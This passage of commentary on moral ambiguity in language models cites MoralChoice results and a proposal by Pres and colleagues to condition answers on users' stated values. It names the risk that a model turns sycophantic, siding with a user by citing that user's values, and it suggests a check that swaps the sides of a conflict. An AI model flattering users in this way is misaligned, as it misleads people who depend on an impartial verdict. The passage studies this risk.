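Reporting the split would avoid both problems, as long as someone has checked it against a survey of people. A model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for that survey. Even after training, the DeepMind model identified only 19.1% of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios as ambiguous.

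Pres and colleagues suggest letting a model's answers vary with the values users state. Users with the same values should get answers that agree, and answers should differ between groups only where their principles do. They present this partly as a way to diagnose models that collapse into an "average" policy. This also risks sycophancy, because a model could justify siding with a user by citing the user's stated values. One way to check is to present a conflict from each side under the same stated values. If the model applies the values rather than flattering the user, its verdict on who was at fault should stay the same.
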